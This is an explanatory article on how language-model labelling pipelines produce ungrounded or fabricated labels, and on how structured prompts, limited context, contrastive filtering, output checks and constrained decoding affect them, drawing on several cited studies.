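# Reducing hallucinated labels from language models: structured prompts, limited context, contrastive filtering and output checks

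## What counts as a hallucinated label, and how does a pipeline produce one?

Text labelling means assigning a category to a piece of writing, such as a topic to a customer's message, a diagnosis code to a medical note, or a clause type to a paragraph of a contract. For a long time, people did this by hand or trained a small classifier on examples they had labelled. Many organisations now use a large language model, which can follow a written description of the categories without any training on the task. They then use the labels to send tickets to departments, produce counts for reports, or train other models.

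Some of these labels have no basis in the text. This is commonly called hallucination, a term researchers use broadly. Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), in *Hallucinations in LLMs*, apply it to output that is factually wrong, self-contradictory or fabricated. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, distinguish output that conflicts with facts about the world from output that departs from the material the model received. A label is a claim about one particular text, so it should be judged by whether that text supports it. An ungrounded label is one that the text the model received does not support, even if the label happens to be true.

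Alansari and Luqman also write that models hallucinate less often when they pick from predefined options than when they write freely, which is plausible because a short list limits what they can invent. But a model that picks "cancellation" from a list of three when nobody has mentioned cancelling has still made something up, and the result looks exactly like a good label. Many pipelines also ask for a reason or a supporting quotation, which the model has to write freely.

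### The pipeline and the four remedies

A labelling pipeline selects text, prompts a language model to label it, checks the answer and passes it on. Kasliwal and Singh (2026), in *Multi-Label Topic Assignment via LLM Distillation*, describe one that eBay uses for messages between buyers and sellers. Software first joins the messages of a thread in order, marks each as the buyer's or the seller's, and submits every message together with the turns before it. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then receives a prompt containing the label schema (112 permitted topics and their definitions) and some worked examples. The prompt instructs it to return a brief reason and a list of labels in JSON, a standard format for structured data. Domain experts audited the output by hand over several rounds while the team revised the prompt. The team then used the finished labels to train smaller, faster models, one of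 which now labels live messages for other automated systems.

The four remedies apply at different points in such a chain. Limiting the context narrows the text selected for each decision. Structured prompts and output formats change the request. Their strictest form is constrained decoding, which blocks every token (a word or piece of a word) that would break the required format.

Contrastive filtering checks labelled examples, for instance before they enter a prompt or a training set. It compares each example with one that should have a different label, either a very similar example or an altered version of the same text, and then keeps, corrects or discards the original.

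Output checks test a model's answer before it is used. A grounding check tests whether the cited evidence occurs in the source and supports the label. A domain rule is a hand-written condition that a valid label must meet. An LLM judge is a language model that assesses another model's output. No controlled experiment seems to have tested all four remedies together, so the evidence for each comes from separate experiments with different tasks and models.

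### One ticket, four failures

Suppose a support desk sorts messages into billing, outage and cancellation. A customer writes, "My card was declined when I renewed." Later the customer writes, "It happened again. Can someone look?" The pipeline has to label the second message. The gold label, the reference answer a human expert would give, is billing. The model returns "cancellation" and cites the quote "please cancel my plan", which the customer never wrote.

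The same message can go wrong in other ways, and they leave different traces.

| Failure | What the model might return | What can expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Label outside the permitted set | "payment-problem" | A lookup in the list of permitted labels |
| Ungrounded label | "Outage", quoting "It happened again", after receiving only the second message | A judgement on whether the quote supports the label |
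| Plausible label with fabricated evidence | "Cancellation", quoting "please cancel my plan" | A search for the quote in the messages |
| Ordinary misclassification of text read correctly | "Outage", quoting "My card was declined", on the theory that the payment system is down | A comparison with the gold label, or a reader who knows the definitions |

It is useful to keep these apart because the checks for them differ so much in effort and coverage. A lookup or a text search takes a few lines of code and can run on every item. Judging whether a quote supports a label takes a person or another model. Gold labels exist only for the sample that experts had time to label. A team that relied on the lookup alone would accept "cancellation" and send the customer with the declined card to the staff who handle departing customers.

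These failures can overlap. The invented quote leaves "cancellation" ungrounded as well as badly evidenced. A correct label can also have a fabricated quote, as "billing" would if the model supported it with "you charged me twice", which appears nowhere in the messages. If the model receives only the second message, even "billing" without a quote is ungrounded, because nothing in "It happened again" points to a payment. A comparison with the gold label would still score it as correct, so accuracy is a poor measure of grounding.

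Labels outside the permitted set are the easiest failure to count. Kasliwal and Singh counted them for the smaller models they had trained on GPT-4o's labels. Across 39,172 test items, their model with one billion parameters (adjustable numerical weights) produced such labels for 42 items, or 0.11%, and their model with eight billion did so for 100, or 0.26%. Most of these labels, such as "shipping-issue" and "return-issue", looked like permitted ones. In production, software maps each one to the permitted label nearest in meaning or discards it.

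*Nemotron-CC-Math* (2025), which documents a large collection of mathematical web text, describes a blunter repair that changed any topic outside the seven permitted categories to "other". Either repair leaves the pipeline with a valid set of labels, but neither checks the new label against the text. A bad mapping can therefore replace an invalid label, which is easy to detect, with a permitted label that is wrong and harder to notice.

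Some tasks have no set of permitted labels, so a pipeline can't detect hallucinated ones by checking them against a list. In *Learning to Predict Usage Options of Product Reviews with LLM-Generated Labels*, Kohlenberg, Horns and colleagues (2024) used language models to write short free-text phrases for what a product could be used for. They left the identification of hallucinated labels to later work.

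### Evidence that was never in the passage

Models also fabricate evidence in real labelling work. Gupta, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Listening Between the Lines*, asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, to label about 6,000 podcast passages by frame, meaning the angle from which a speaker presents a subject. The prompt defined six frames (social, health, legal, financial, security and moral) and asked for the single best one and key phrases from the passage. In one passage, the speaker praised 25 crops and the farming systems people might build around them. The model returned "Legal", with the key phrases "law", "regulation" and "court".

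None of those words occurs in the passage, but they appear almost word for word in the prompt's definition of the legal frame, which mentions laws, regulations and court decisions. The model seems to have filled the evidence field from the definition of the label it had chosen. Gupta and colleagues do not draw that connection, but they also observed an error consistent with it. The model occasionally chose the right frame but listed "phrase1" and "phrase2" as its evidence, copying the placeholders from the prompt's sample output.

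An expert reviewed 600 of the model's answers, 100 for each frame. In the results table, accuracy ranges from 32% for legal to 76% for social, but the accompanying text lists health, at 41%, as the lowest. Gupta and colleagues report that the model invented phrases across frame types, but not how often. The study therefore shows that the failure happens, but it gives no rate that could be applied to another task, let alone to a much stronger current model.

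An exact word match, the simplest form of quote checking, catches the crop example. Two other cases from the same study are harder. In one, the model cited "looking forward" where the speaker had said "I don't look forward". An exact match would flag the trivial change from "look" to "looking", while a looser match would accept the phrase despite the missing "don't".

In the other, a speaker described the pleasure of flying an old warplane, and the model labelled the passage "Security" based on the phrases "aircraft" and "war birds". Both phrases appear in the passage, so searching for them would not reveal that the label is ungrounded.

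The prompt also had no "none of these" option, so a passage that fitted none of the six frames would always get a wrong one. A request for key phrases then encouraged the model to justify that choice.

### Sorting errors in radiology reports

The number of errors that count as hallucinations depends a good deal on how researchers classify errors. Wang, Figueredo and colleagues (2026), in *Standardizing Longitudinal Chest X-ray Report Evaluation via Large Language Model Annotation*, used language models to label how patients' conditions had changed between X-rays. Their pipeline splits a report into sentences and prompts the model to check each one for a comparison with an earlier examination. If there is one, the model picks the relevant finding from a list of 50 terms and labels it improved, worsened or unchanged.

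The test covered 1,975 sentences from 500 reports that physicians had annotated. Wang and colleagues then manually reviewed every error made by Qwen2.5-32B, the open model they had selected for large-scale use. They adapted a scheme that Jan-Christoph Klie and colleagues published in 2023 for comparing noisy annotations with corrected ones.

For the labels of improvement and decline, the model made 77 errors:

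- 48 (62.3%) were inconsistencies, in which the gold data treated similar wording differently. Most involved words such as "developing" or "increased", whose interpretation depended on the patient's earlier reports.
- 27 (35.1%) were true errors, in which the model mishandled something in the sentence. It returned "no change" for a sentence about "minimal residual" gas under the skin, for example, although "residual" implies that there had been more.
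- One was a mistake in the gold label.
- One was a hallucination.

The only hallucination came from a sentence reporting that a previous distention of the stomach had gone, which the model linked to "low lung volumes". The gold data labeled the finding "abnormal", but Wang and colleagues had left that label off the list in the prompt because it names no specific disease, so the model could not choose the correct answer. The prompt also asked for the most closely related item without offering a way to decline.

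The next step included the label "unmentioned" to keep the model from guessing, and the model chose it. That was arguably a sensible answer to a question that was already wrong, since the sentence has nothing to do with lung volumes, but it was scored as an error because the gold label was "improved".

One hallucination in 77 errors is a reassuring figure, but it depends partly on how hallucination is defined. Wang and colleagues treat hallucination as not applicable to the yes-or-no question about comparisons, since the task is binary. Under the broader definition of an ungrounded label, a "yes" for a sentence that compares nothing would count. The inconsistencies also complicate the figure. In many of them, as with the customer's second message, the deciding information was in an earlier document that the model did not have, so a match with the gold label would sometimes have been luck.

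Wang and colleagues rank true errors as the most damaging to later uses of the labels, ahead of hallucinations. A check that caught every hallucination, in their narrow sense of the word, would have removed one error and left 76.

### Why a model answers anyway

The podcast prompt and the list of findings gave the model no option to decline to answer. Adding that option helps, but perhaps less than one would hope. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) took 500 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance examinations and replaced the correct option in each with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-4o chose the new option in 38.2% of cases. GPT-5 chose it in only 19.2%, although it was the most accurate of the five models on the original questions.

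The test differs slightly from labeling a vague support ticket. The question was still complete, so a model that knew the missing answer might have had some reason not to choose "insufficient information". The models are also no longer current. Still, the right response was available, and every model usually failed to choose it.

Tahermazandarani and colleagues suggest that models may learn to prefer giving an answer because they train mostly on tasks where a correct one exists. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that scoring also encourages guessing when it rewards correct answers but treats mistakes and abstentions alike.

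Suppose a correct label scores one point, a wrong label or an abstention scores zero, and a guess has probability *p* of being right. A guess then scores *p* on average, so guessing beats abstaining whenever *p* is above zero. If a wrong label instead loses *c* points, a guess scores *p* − *c*(1 − *p*) on average, which is positive only when *p* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*). With a penalty of one point, the model should answer only when it is more than 50% sure. A blind guess among billing, outage and cancellation has a one-in-three chance of being right and loses a third of a point on average, so "cannot tell" is the better reply.

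A model may detect that information is missing and still answer. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) describes models that detect that a question is under-specified, continue reasoning and give a definite answer. This gap between detection and abstention remained in two open models after additional training meant to close it. In the support example, such a model might generate reasoning that "it" could refer to anything and still output "cancellation".

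## How do definitions, instructions and examples in the prompt change the labels?

A model that returns "cancellation" for "It happened again. Can someone look?" may have received only the message and three category names. It has to guess where the support desk separates a billing problem from an outage, and whether it may decline to answer. A structured prompt settles such points in advance. It defines each label, sets an order for the decision, offers a way to decline, asks for a quote copied from the text, and gives a few solved examples. For the support desk it could read:

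> Label the customer's latest message. Use earlier messages to work out what it refers to.
>
> *Billing*: a charge, refund, invoice or failed payment. A request to end the plan doesn't count.
>
> *Outage*: the customer can't reach or use the service. A failed payment doesn't count.
>
> *Cancellation*: the customer asks to end the plan. A complaint without that request doesn't count.
>
> 1. Copy the words that show what the customer needs, exactly as written.
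> 2. Choose the label whose definition fits those words. If two fit, choose the one the customer wants action on.
> 3. If the need is clear but fits no definition, answer "none of these".
> 4. If the messages don't show what the customer needs, answer "cannot tell" and leave the quote empty.
>
> Example: "The app won't load, and I've paid for this month." Quote: "The app won't load". Label: outage.
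>
> Example: "Any update?", with no earlier message. Quote: (empty). Label: cannot tell.

The definitions are meant to prevent ordinary misclassification. If the outage definition listed only what counts as an outage, a model could arguably label the declined card as one, but the exclusion "Not a failed payment" rules that out. The tie rule in step 2 covers messages that meet two definitions, such as "You charged me twice, so end my plan".

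Steps 3 and 4 both reduce ungrounded labels, but they handle different situations. A customer's request for the company's postal address is clear but fits no category. Without the earlier message, "It happened again" might fit any category. If both cases got the same answer, the desk couldn't tell whether it needed a new category or more context.

Requiring a quote helps expose fabricated evidence because software can search for the quoted words, though the model can still invent them. The list of labels discourages answers that aren't on it, such as "payment-problem", and an enforced output format can block them outright. The examples show what a finished answer looks like and where the boundary between labels lies. Good boundary cases often come from near-miss pairs, which are selected as part of contrastive filtering.

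### Evidence before the label, or after it?

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on those before it. If the label comes first, the model writes the quote to fit it. The podcast model may have done this when it supported "Legal" with words from that label's definition. Asking for the quote first means it can influence the label.

That is a reasonable argument for putting the quote first, but no published test seems to isolate the effect of its position. Zhao and Goto (2025), in *Can Frontier LLMs Replace Annotators in Biomedical Text Mining*, tested something close to it. They ran GPT-4o on seven biomedical datasets with two prompts, a basic one that asked for the structured answer straight away and another that had the model write out its reasoning before answering.

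They scored the results with F1, which combines precision (*P*, the share of the model's labels that are right) and recall (*R*, the share of gold labels it finds). F1 is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), so a low value of either lowers it. Having the model reason before labeling raised F1 on all seven datasets, by 4.4 to 16.5 points on a scale of 0 to 100. For topic labels on COVID-19 papers, F1 rose from 74.4 to 87.3.

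The result supports the order only indirectly, because reasoning differs from quoting. Many newer models also reason before they answer without being told to, so they probably have less to gain.

An experiment in *Tracing Hallucinations in LLM Reasoning for UML Class Diagram Generation* (Rahmanian, Khomh and colleagues, 2026) did include a quotation rule. The models turned written requirements into class diagrams, which show the kinds of objects in a program and how they relate. This task is generation rather than labelling, but the models make a similar mistake when they add things the text does not support.

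Rahmanian and colleagues sorted the errors in 60 outputs from DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, into eleven types and turned seven of these into rules for the prompt. The model had to justify each class with a quotation, state quantities only where the text supported them, and reread the requirements before finishing. On 13 test cases, the rules raised the average F1 of three smaller open models by 4.0 points, with individual gains of 2.6 to 5.2.

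The other four types became a review step, in which the model compared its finished diagram with its own reasoning. This step changed the scores by −1.0, −1.3 and +0.8 points, with no consistent benefit. The test of the prompt rules used a very bare baseline prompt and added all the rules at once, so the quotation rule may have produced much of the gain or none of it.

Asking for a quote doesn't replace a grounding check, even when the quote comes first. DeepSeek-R1 often repeated a requirement word for word and then drew a conclusion that the words did not support. For example, it took a statement that a project "produces" a system to mean that the system could not exist without the project.

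Feldman, Foulds and Pan (2023), in *Trapping LLM "Hallucinations" Using Tagged Context Prompts*, added a numbered tag to each sentence of a passage and asked OpenAI models of the time to cite sources when answering questions. Of 244 tagged responses, all but one cited at least one of the supplied tags.

A response counted as correct if it contained at least one matching tag, so the result shows that the models could copy a tag, not that the tagged sentence supported the answer. The models mostly pointed out when the passage and the question did not match, but those mismatches were obvious, such as a question about chess with a passage about France. A vague support ticket is harder to recognise as unanswerable.

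### What the examples teach

Ul Haq, Rigoni and Sperduti (2025), in *LLMs as Data Annotators*, measured how worked examples affect named-entity recognition, the task of marking names of people, places, organisations and similar items in a sentence. Five models labelled sentences with no examples or with 25, 50 or 75 examples, which were either chosen at random or retrieved for their similarity to the sentence being labelled. The examples came from a human-labelled pool equal to about 30% of the training data.

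Ul Haq and colleagues did not score the labels directly. They trained a smaller model, RoBERTa, on them and tested it on sentences labelled by people, so the scores are one step removed from the quality of the labels. These are the F1 scores for two of the models on CoNLL-2003, a standard set of news sentences:

| Model that wrote the labels | No examples | 25 random examples | 25 retrieved examples |
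|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 37.4 | 78.8 | 88.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 71.7 | 79.2 | 89.0 |

With human labels, RoBERTa scored 92.1.

Much of Qwen's rise from 37 to 88 probably came from learning the output format rather than learning what a person or a place is. The prompt without examples asked for JSON "as shown below" but showed no sample. GPT-4o mini, which ran with a feature that guaranteed the structure of its output, scored 71.7 without examples. The four models without that guarantee scored between 32 and 38 without examples, then reached 69 to 79 with 25 random examples.

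The instructions also told the models to label each word that matched a category, but didn't show what to do with words that matched none. After training on Qwen's labels, RoBERTa had a precision of only 27% and a recall of 61%, as one would expect if Qwen had labeled far too many words.

Retrieved examples added another 9 points for Qwen and 10 for GPT-4o mini over random ones. Format learning doesn't easily explain this gain, because random examples already show the format. Retrieved examples probably convey conventions that a model would otherwise have to guess. In one printed prompt, the task was to find the names in a headline about a South African king's skull that turned out to be a Scottish woman's. Several retrieved examples labelled "South African" as "miscellaneous", because the dataset does not treat nationalities as places, and the model labelled "Scottish" the same way.

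Retrieval did not always help. On WNUT-17, a set of unusual names in noisy text, Qwen did better with 25 random examples (51.5) than with 25 retrieved ones (49.1). On soft skills in job advertisements, the best result with any model was 34.1, far below the 54.8 that RoBERTa reached with human labels.

In another printed prompt from the job advertisements, the model apparently did not follow its examples. The sentence to label was "Very good understanding of test automation frameworks". Five of the six examples contained similar technical phrases in which the annotators had marked no skill, but the model marked "test automation frameworks" as a skill.

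### Conventions that a model cannot guess

Zhao and Goto found a related problem in one dataset, where GPT-4 returned too many labels. The task was to list which chemicals a medical abstract links to which diseases. The gold data had an average of 2.16 links per test item, but GPT-4, given three random examples, returned 2.88, a third too many. A smaller model trained on the dataset returned 2.27. GPT-4 still had the higher F1, so the model with the closer count was not better at finding the right links.

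The researchers suspected that GPT-4 understood the medicine but not the dataset's conventions, and the errors they describe fit that explanation. Under one set of guidelines, a drug that relieves a disease has a "negative correlation" with it. GPT-4 labelled the relation between a drug and the heart rhythm disorder it controlled a "positive correlation", presumably because the effect was good for the patient. Elsewhere it marked the word "deficiency" as a disease, although the guidelines exclude that word on its own.

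Zhao and Goto found that putting whole guideline documents in the prompt, some as long as 16 pages, brought negligible improvement. Selecting only the parts relevant to each case usually worked better. On BioRED, a dataset of relations between genes, drugs, diseases and other biomedical entities, combining this selection with reasoning before answering raised F1 from 40.6 to 56.7. On the chemical–disease task, combining it with retrieved examples lowered F1 from 65.4 to 64.7.

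The BioRED procedure also split the decision into steps and checked the draft answer against the rules, so the 16-point gain reflects the whole procedure, not just the added definitions.

A full structured prompt can appear to help even more. In *STaR-DRO*, Fodeh, Puthiaraju and colleagues (2026) labelled patient-clinician messages with nine communication codes, such as giving information or sharing a decision, and 38 sub-codes. Their prompt had six parts, including rules for separating similar codes, information about who sent the message, a strict output format and a final self-check. The model also had to quote the supporting words from the message.

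The prompt raised F1 by an average of 15.9 points for codes and 17.4 points for the supporting words across four Llama models from Meta, without worked examples or extra training. The gains differed widely between models. Llama-3.1-8B went from 0 to 52.8 on codes. If it is one of the four, as it appears to be, it accounts for about 13 of the 15.9 points, and the other three models gained an average of only 3.6.

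The prompt got usable labels from a model that had produced none, which is valuable to a hospital that has that model. A team whose current prompt already produces sensible labels can expect a much smaller improvement.

### Whose definition of "toxic"?

All of this assumes that a model applies the definition it receives. Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, researchers at the California Institute of Technology, questioned this because a model's training data already contains many uses of a word such as "toxic". In *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (2026), they tested nine models on five collections of online messages, each with its own definition of toxic, hateful or offensive content.

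The differences between such definitions are easy to miss. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels* (2026), a plain-language account of the study, gives the example "you are awful at this". A gaming company might call that toxic because it insults another player, but it might be acceptable under a definition of hate speech because it doesn't attack a protected group.

Each model labelled 1,000 messages from each collection, first with only the concept's name and then with the official definition, four examples, or both. The definition raised average accuracy across the nine models from 80.3% to 82.0%. The paper's text gives a gain of 2.2 points, which matches the average gain for the six models at the core of its analysis.

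Casanova and colleagues report that better prompts corrected only 34.8% of the models' original errors. A note to one of their tables indicates that this figure includes prompts with deliberately wrong definitions, so it does not show how many errors correct definitions alone can fix.

Their other results allow a rough estimate of how many errors the correct definition fixed. The definition changed 11.3% of the labels, and with only two possible labels, each change either fixes an error or introduces one. If both averages cover the same models, a net gain of 1.7 points implies about 6.5 fixes and 4.8 new errors per 100 messages. There were originally 19.7 errors per 100, so the definition fixed about a third of them. This is consistent with the headline figure, but the new errors cancelled most of the benefit.

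Errors that the models made with high confidence were the hardest to correct. Changing the prompt corrected 51.8% of errors when the model had reported 60–70% confidence, but only 20.8% when it had reported more than 90%. In a separate test, six of the models received examples, then the definition, then a request to reconsider. After all three attempts, they had corrected 18.7% of their errors.

Casanova and colleagues also supplied definitions from the wrong collection. Narrow definitions, which required an attack on an identity group, made the models under-label by 7 to 12 percentage points, while broad ones made them over-label by 9 to 13. The models were clearly using the supplied text, but their average confidence stayed between 85% and 91%, so a team that had pasted in the wrong definition would not notice the mistake from the confidence scores.

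One wrong definition gave higher accuracy than the correct ones, 82.6% against 82.0%, but the difference may mean little. The 82.6% average leaves out the Fox News comments, because that definition was the correct one for them, and the models generally had difficulty with those comments.

The models seem to combine the supplied definition with one they already hold. Casanova and colleagues acknowledge that some of the persistent errors may instead come from the human annotators, who may not have followed the official definition exactly. A model that did follow it would then be marked wrong. The study concentrated on toxicity, and none of its nine models is newer than January 2025. Current models may follow definitions more closely, but that needs testing.

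*The Strong Pull of Prior Knowledge* (2024) reports similar resistance to examples in emotion labelling, and the resistance was stronger in larger models. In the toxicity study, size was a poor predictor of how many errors a model corrected. A Mistral model with 24 billion parameters corrected 44.2% of its errors, compared with 31.3% for a Llama model with 70 billion.

Casanova and colleagues suggest asking a model to explain the concept in its own words before using it to label. Models whose explanations were closer to the official definition tended to label more accurately, with a correlation of 0.41 after allowing for differences between collections. The correlation is too weak for this check to replace a test on labelled messages, but the check could help a team choose which models to test first.

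### Choosing the wording

The choice of definition can greatly affect accuracy on a particular collection. On the Fox News comments, accuracy ranged from 61.6% with a definition of gaming toxicity to 78.4% with a definition of hate speech written for Twitter. These definitions describe different concepts, so rewording a single definition would probably change accuracy less. The gap is still a good reason for a team to compare several plausible definitions before choosing one.

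Such comparisons need enough labelled examples. Casanova and colleagues used a program to search 100 labelled messages for the examples that gave the best accuracy. With the chosen examples, Llama-3.1-8B's score on the main test fell from 76.7% to 72.3%, and Llama-3.3-70B's fell from 80.5% to 77.5%. The average across all nine models barely changed.

Overfitting is probably part of the explanation. If a prompt is right 80% of the time, its score on 100 random messages has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 percentage points. That is more than twice the average gain from adding the correct definition. A search through many candidates can easily pick a prompt that scored well on those 100 messages by chance. But Llama-3.1-8B also did worse with four random examples, so examples in general may have been unhelpful for that model.

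A development set can be too easy as well as too small. Klem and Al (2025), in *LLMs for LLMs*, wrote prompts for finding information in contracts and compared paraphrases of them on 50 short documents. They had no legal experts, so they used only five of the dataset's 41 kinds of question, ones that a layperson could check: the document's name, the parties and three dates. Wording that works well for finding a date may not be the best for finding a liability clause, and a development set without such clauses can't show whether it is.

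Zhao and Goto had a language model repeatedly revise the prompt to bring the predicted labels closer to the gold ones. This raised F1 by 2.4 points on one dataset and 1.6 on another. Some revisions contained useful warnings against overusing a topic, but others only listed the label frequencies from the test batch, which didn't help with labeling an individual text. Zhao and Goto advise against using the method in production because of the computation it requires.

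### Too many "cannot tells"

Most labelling prompts should give the model a way to decline. Klem and Al told their model to answer "Does not exist" when a contract lacked the requested information. The toxicity prompts offered only two labels, even for fragments such as "noob" and "bot", whose meaning depended on a conversation the model was not given.

The opposite risk is that a model declines when the answer is clear. There is little evidence on this. In the three-attempt test, Casanova and colleagues had to drop 78.8% of the sampled messages for Llama-3.1-8B because the model refused to classify them. The prompts had no "cannot tell" option, and the messages were often abusive, so safety training may have caused the refusals. That figure is therefore a poor guide to how a ticket-labelling model would behave.

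A team can check for the problem by including clear messages in its development set and counting how many come back without a label. Accuracy on the labeled messages alone won't show how many were left unlabeled. For example, if the model labels 95 of 100 messages with one prompt and gets 85 right, but labels only 60 with a more cautious prompt and gets 57 right, the cautious prompt has better accuracy (95% against 89%) and produces seven fewer errors, but it also sends 35 more messages to staff.

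## Does a fixed output format make the labels correct?

Even when a prompt lists three permitted labels, a model can return one that isn't on the list, such as "payment-problem". Constrained decoding prevents this by allowing the model to write only answers that fit the label schema. But a permitted label can still be wrong, and sometimes the constraint causes the error by forcing the model to pick a label when it would otherwise have sensibly declined.

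### From schema to permitted tokens

The support desk's schema might require a JSON object with one field, "label", whose value is "billing", "outage" or "cancellation". Software translates this into a grammar, a set of rules that defines every acceptable output, including its brackets and quotation marks. Before the model writes each token, a parser (a program that checks text against a grammar) reads the output so far and works out which tokens could still lead to an acceptable answer.

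*Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) describes an early version of this method. That version needed the model's probabilities for every possible next token, which commercial services such as OpenAI's did not provide at the time. The large providers now run the procedure themselves and sell it as "structured output".

A model's tokens don't always match the units in a grammar's rules. A model may write "cancellation" as two tokens, "cancel" and "lation", or use one token for the last letters and the closing quotation mark. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) identifies this mismatch as the main source of complexity in grammar-constrained decoding software.

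Once the software knows the permitted tokens, it sets the probability of every other token to zero. This is masking. The remaining probabilities no longer add up to one, so the software divides each by their total, which is renormalisation. If *p*(*x*) is the model's original probability for a permitted token *x*, the new probability is:

*q*(*x*) = *p*(*x*) / (the sum of *p* over all permitted tokens)

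Suppose the model receives only "It happened again. Can someone look?" and, for simplicity, that each possible answer is a single token. The model strongly favours "cannot tell", but the schema leaves that answer out:

| Answer | Model's probability | Probability after masking |
|---|---|---|
| Billing | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Outage | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| Cancellation | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Cannot tell | 0.80 | 0 |

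The three permitted labels have a combined probability of 0.20, so dividing by 0.20 multiplies each by five. A pipeline that takes the most likely answer records "billing" with a probability of 0.50. Without the constraint, the model would probably have written "cannot tell", the pipeline would have rejected it as invalid, and someone might have looked at the ticket.

Masking has kept the ratios between the three labels, so 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 are the correct probabilities if one of the three must apply. That assumption comes from the schema and is false for this message.

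The result also doesn't show how much probability the mask removed. If the model had given another message billing 0.50, outage 0.30 and cancellation 0.20 before masking, the final numbers would be the same, so no confidence threshold applied after masking could separate the two messages. If the serving software can return the original probabilities, a team can log their total over the permitted labels. A total as low as 0.20 is a good reason to check the message or the schema.

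### Labels longer than one token

Masking can distort the result further when an answer takes several tokens. Suppose the desk renames the label "cancellation" to "account closure", and a customer writes that they are locked out. The model gives "account locked" a probability of 0.55, "billing" 0.30, "outage" 0.10 and "account closure" 0.05. "Account locked" is not a permitted label.

The first token "account" therefore has a probability of 60%. The mask allows this token because "account closure" is still a possible label. After "account", the mask permits only "closure", so the pipeline returns "account closure" 60% of the time, although the model gave that label a probability of 5%.

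Comparing only the complete permitted labels gives a different result. Their probabilities add up to 0.45, and dividing each by that total gives billing 67%, outage 22% and account closure 11%. Step-by-step masking ranked account closure first, although the model considers it the least likely of the three.

*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a starker example with strings of five zeros and ones. Its grammar accepts all 16 strings that start with 1, but only one that starts with 0, which is 00000. If the model assigns every string the same probability, 00000 should come up once in 17 times, but masking produces it half the time. This happens because the mask allows both first tokens without adjusting for how many acceptable strings start with each.

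The exact correction weights each permitted token by the probability that the model, without the format constraint, would then complete an acceptable answer. For "account" that probability is 0.05/0.60, or one in twelve, which reduces its 0.60 to 0.05. In practice, nobody can compute this weight exactly for long outputs. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) reports that an earlier method of estimating it could need thousands of samples before it began to converge.

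Özgü and colleagues instead trained a small model on 1,000 unconstrained outputs per grammar to estimate the weight. Averaged across grammars, the corrected outputs were four to five times closer to the ideal distribution than masked ones, by a standard distance measure. Generation took at most 25% longer. They measured how closely the outputs followed the language model's own probabilities, not whether the answers were right.

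A short label list allows simpler fixes. Software can compare the probabilities of the complete labels, or the schema can use codes that differ in their first token, such as A, B and C, and the prompt can define each code. Neither fix adds the missing "cannot tell" option.

### Valid JSON with wrong values

Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026), in *The Structured Output Benchmark*, measured how often well-formed answers contain the right values. They gave 21 models a passage, a question and a JSON schema, and compared each returned value with a reference answer. The main set has 5,000 text records built from Wikipedia passages. The task is extraction rather than labelling, but a label in a JSON field can also be wrong when the format is correct.

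Most models followed the schema almost perfectly without enforcement. GPT-5.4 followed it on 99.97% of the text records but got every value right on only about 49%. The open model GLM-4.7 had the best score for individual values, at 83.0%.

Some of the missing 17 points have causes other than hallucination. Scoring requires an exact match, so "United States" scores zero when the reference answer is "American", and a correct list in a different order loses points for every item out of place. A response that breaks the schema scores zero for all its values, which could account for up to 2.8 of GLM-4.7's 17 missing points. Singh and colleagues also estimate that about 3% of the text records had errors in the reference answers.

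A second score gives partial credit for shared words, and GLM-4.7 gets 88.4% on it. That score is too generous in other cases. For a meeting about a product aimed at people aged "15 to 35 years", one model returned "25 to 35". This answer gets the target market wrong but earns more than half the credit because of the words it shares with the reference.

The researchers' company also entered its own model, Interfaze-Beta, which came fifth on text. That is a reason to be careful with the ranking, but it matters less for the gap between valid and correct answers, which appeared in all 21 models.

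In a small side experiment, Singh and colleagues had the providers enforce the schema instead of only stating it in the prompt. They tested three models on 115 long meeting transcripts. The last column below is the share of correct values divided by the share of valid responses. Because invalid responses score zero, this gives the accuracy within valid responses.

| Model | Valid responses, stated → enforced | Correct values, all responses | Correct values, valid responses only |
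|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% → 95.6% | 23.7% → 27.0% | 27.6% → 28.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 77.3% → 86.9% | 19.0% → 21.2% | 24.6% → 24.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.9% → 80.8% | 18.0% → 17.3% | 20.7% → 21.4% |

Enforcing the output format changed how many responses were valid but barely affected the values in them. Some responses were still invalid. The 2,048-token limit may explain some of these failures, because a response cut off partway through is not valid JSON.

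Constrained decoding can have an even smaller direct benefit for labels. The small models that eBay trained to assign topics rarely went outside the permitted list. Constrained decoding would have removed those few invalid labels but would not have corrected any errors in the rest of the output.

### When enforcement repairs the answer

Researchers disagree about whether enforcing a format also changes how often the answer is right. Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, found a large gain. Chavan tested five open models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 14 hand-written tasks, such as reading a receipt or filling in a function call. Enforcing the format made every output valid. With the better of two decoding tools, Llama-3.2-1B's content score rose from 77.1% to 98.6%.

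Most of this gain probably came from repairing the output format. Without enforcement, Llama-3.2-1B broke the schema on three of the 14 tasks. Three tasks out of 14 are worth 21.4 points, close to the 21.5-point gain. On the receipt task, two other models found the right prices but scored zero because they wrote them as text, such as "$4.98", where the schema required a number. With enforcement, they scored full marks.

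Enforcing the output format could not supply content that a model had left out. One task asked for a web search and an email, and Qwen3-0.6B produced only the search under every condition. The schema accepted a single action, so the output was valid. Llama-3.2-1B produced both actions, but the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." The output still got full marks because the scoring for function calls checked only that the required parts were present. A compulsory "reason" field in a labelling schema could be filled with equally meaningless text.

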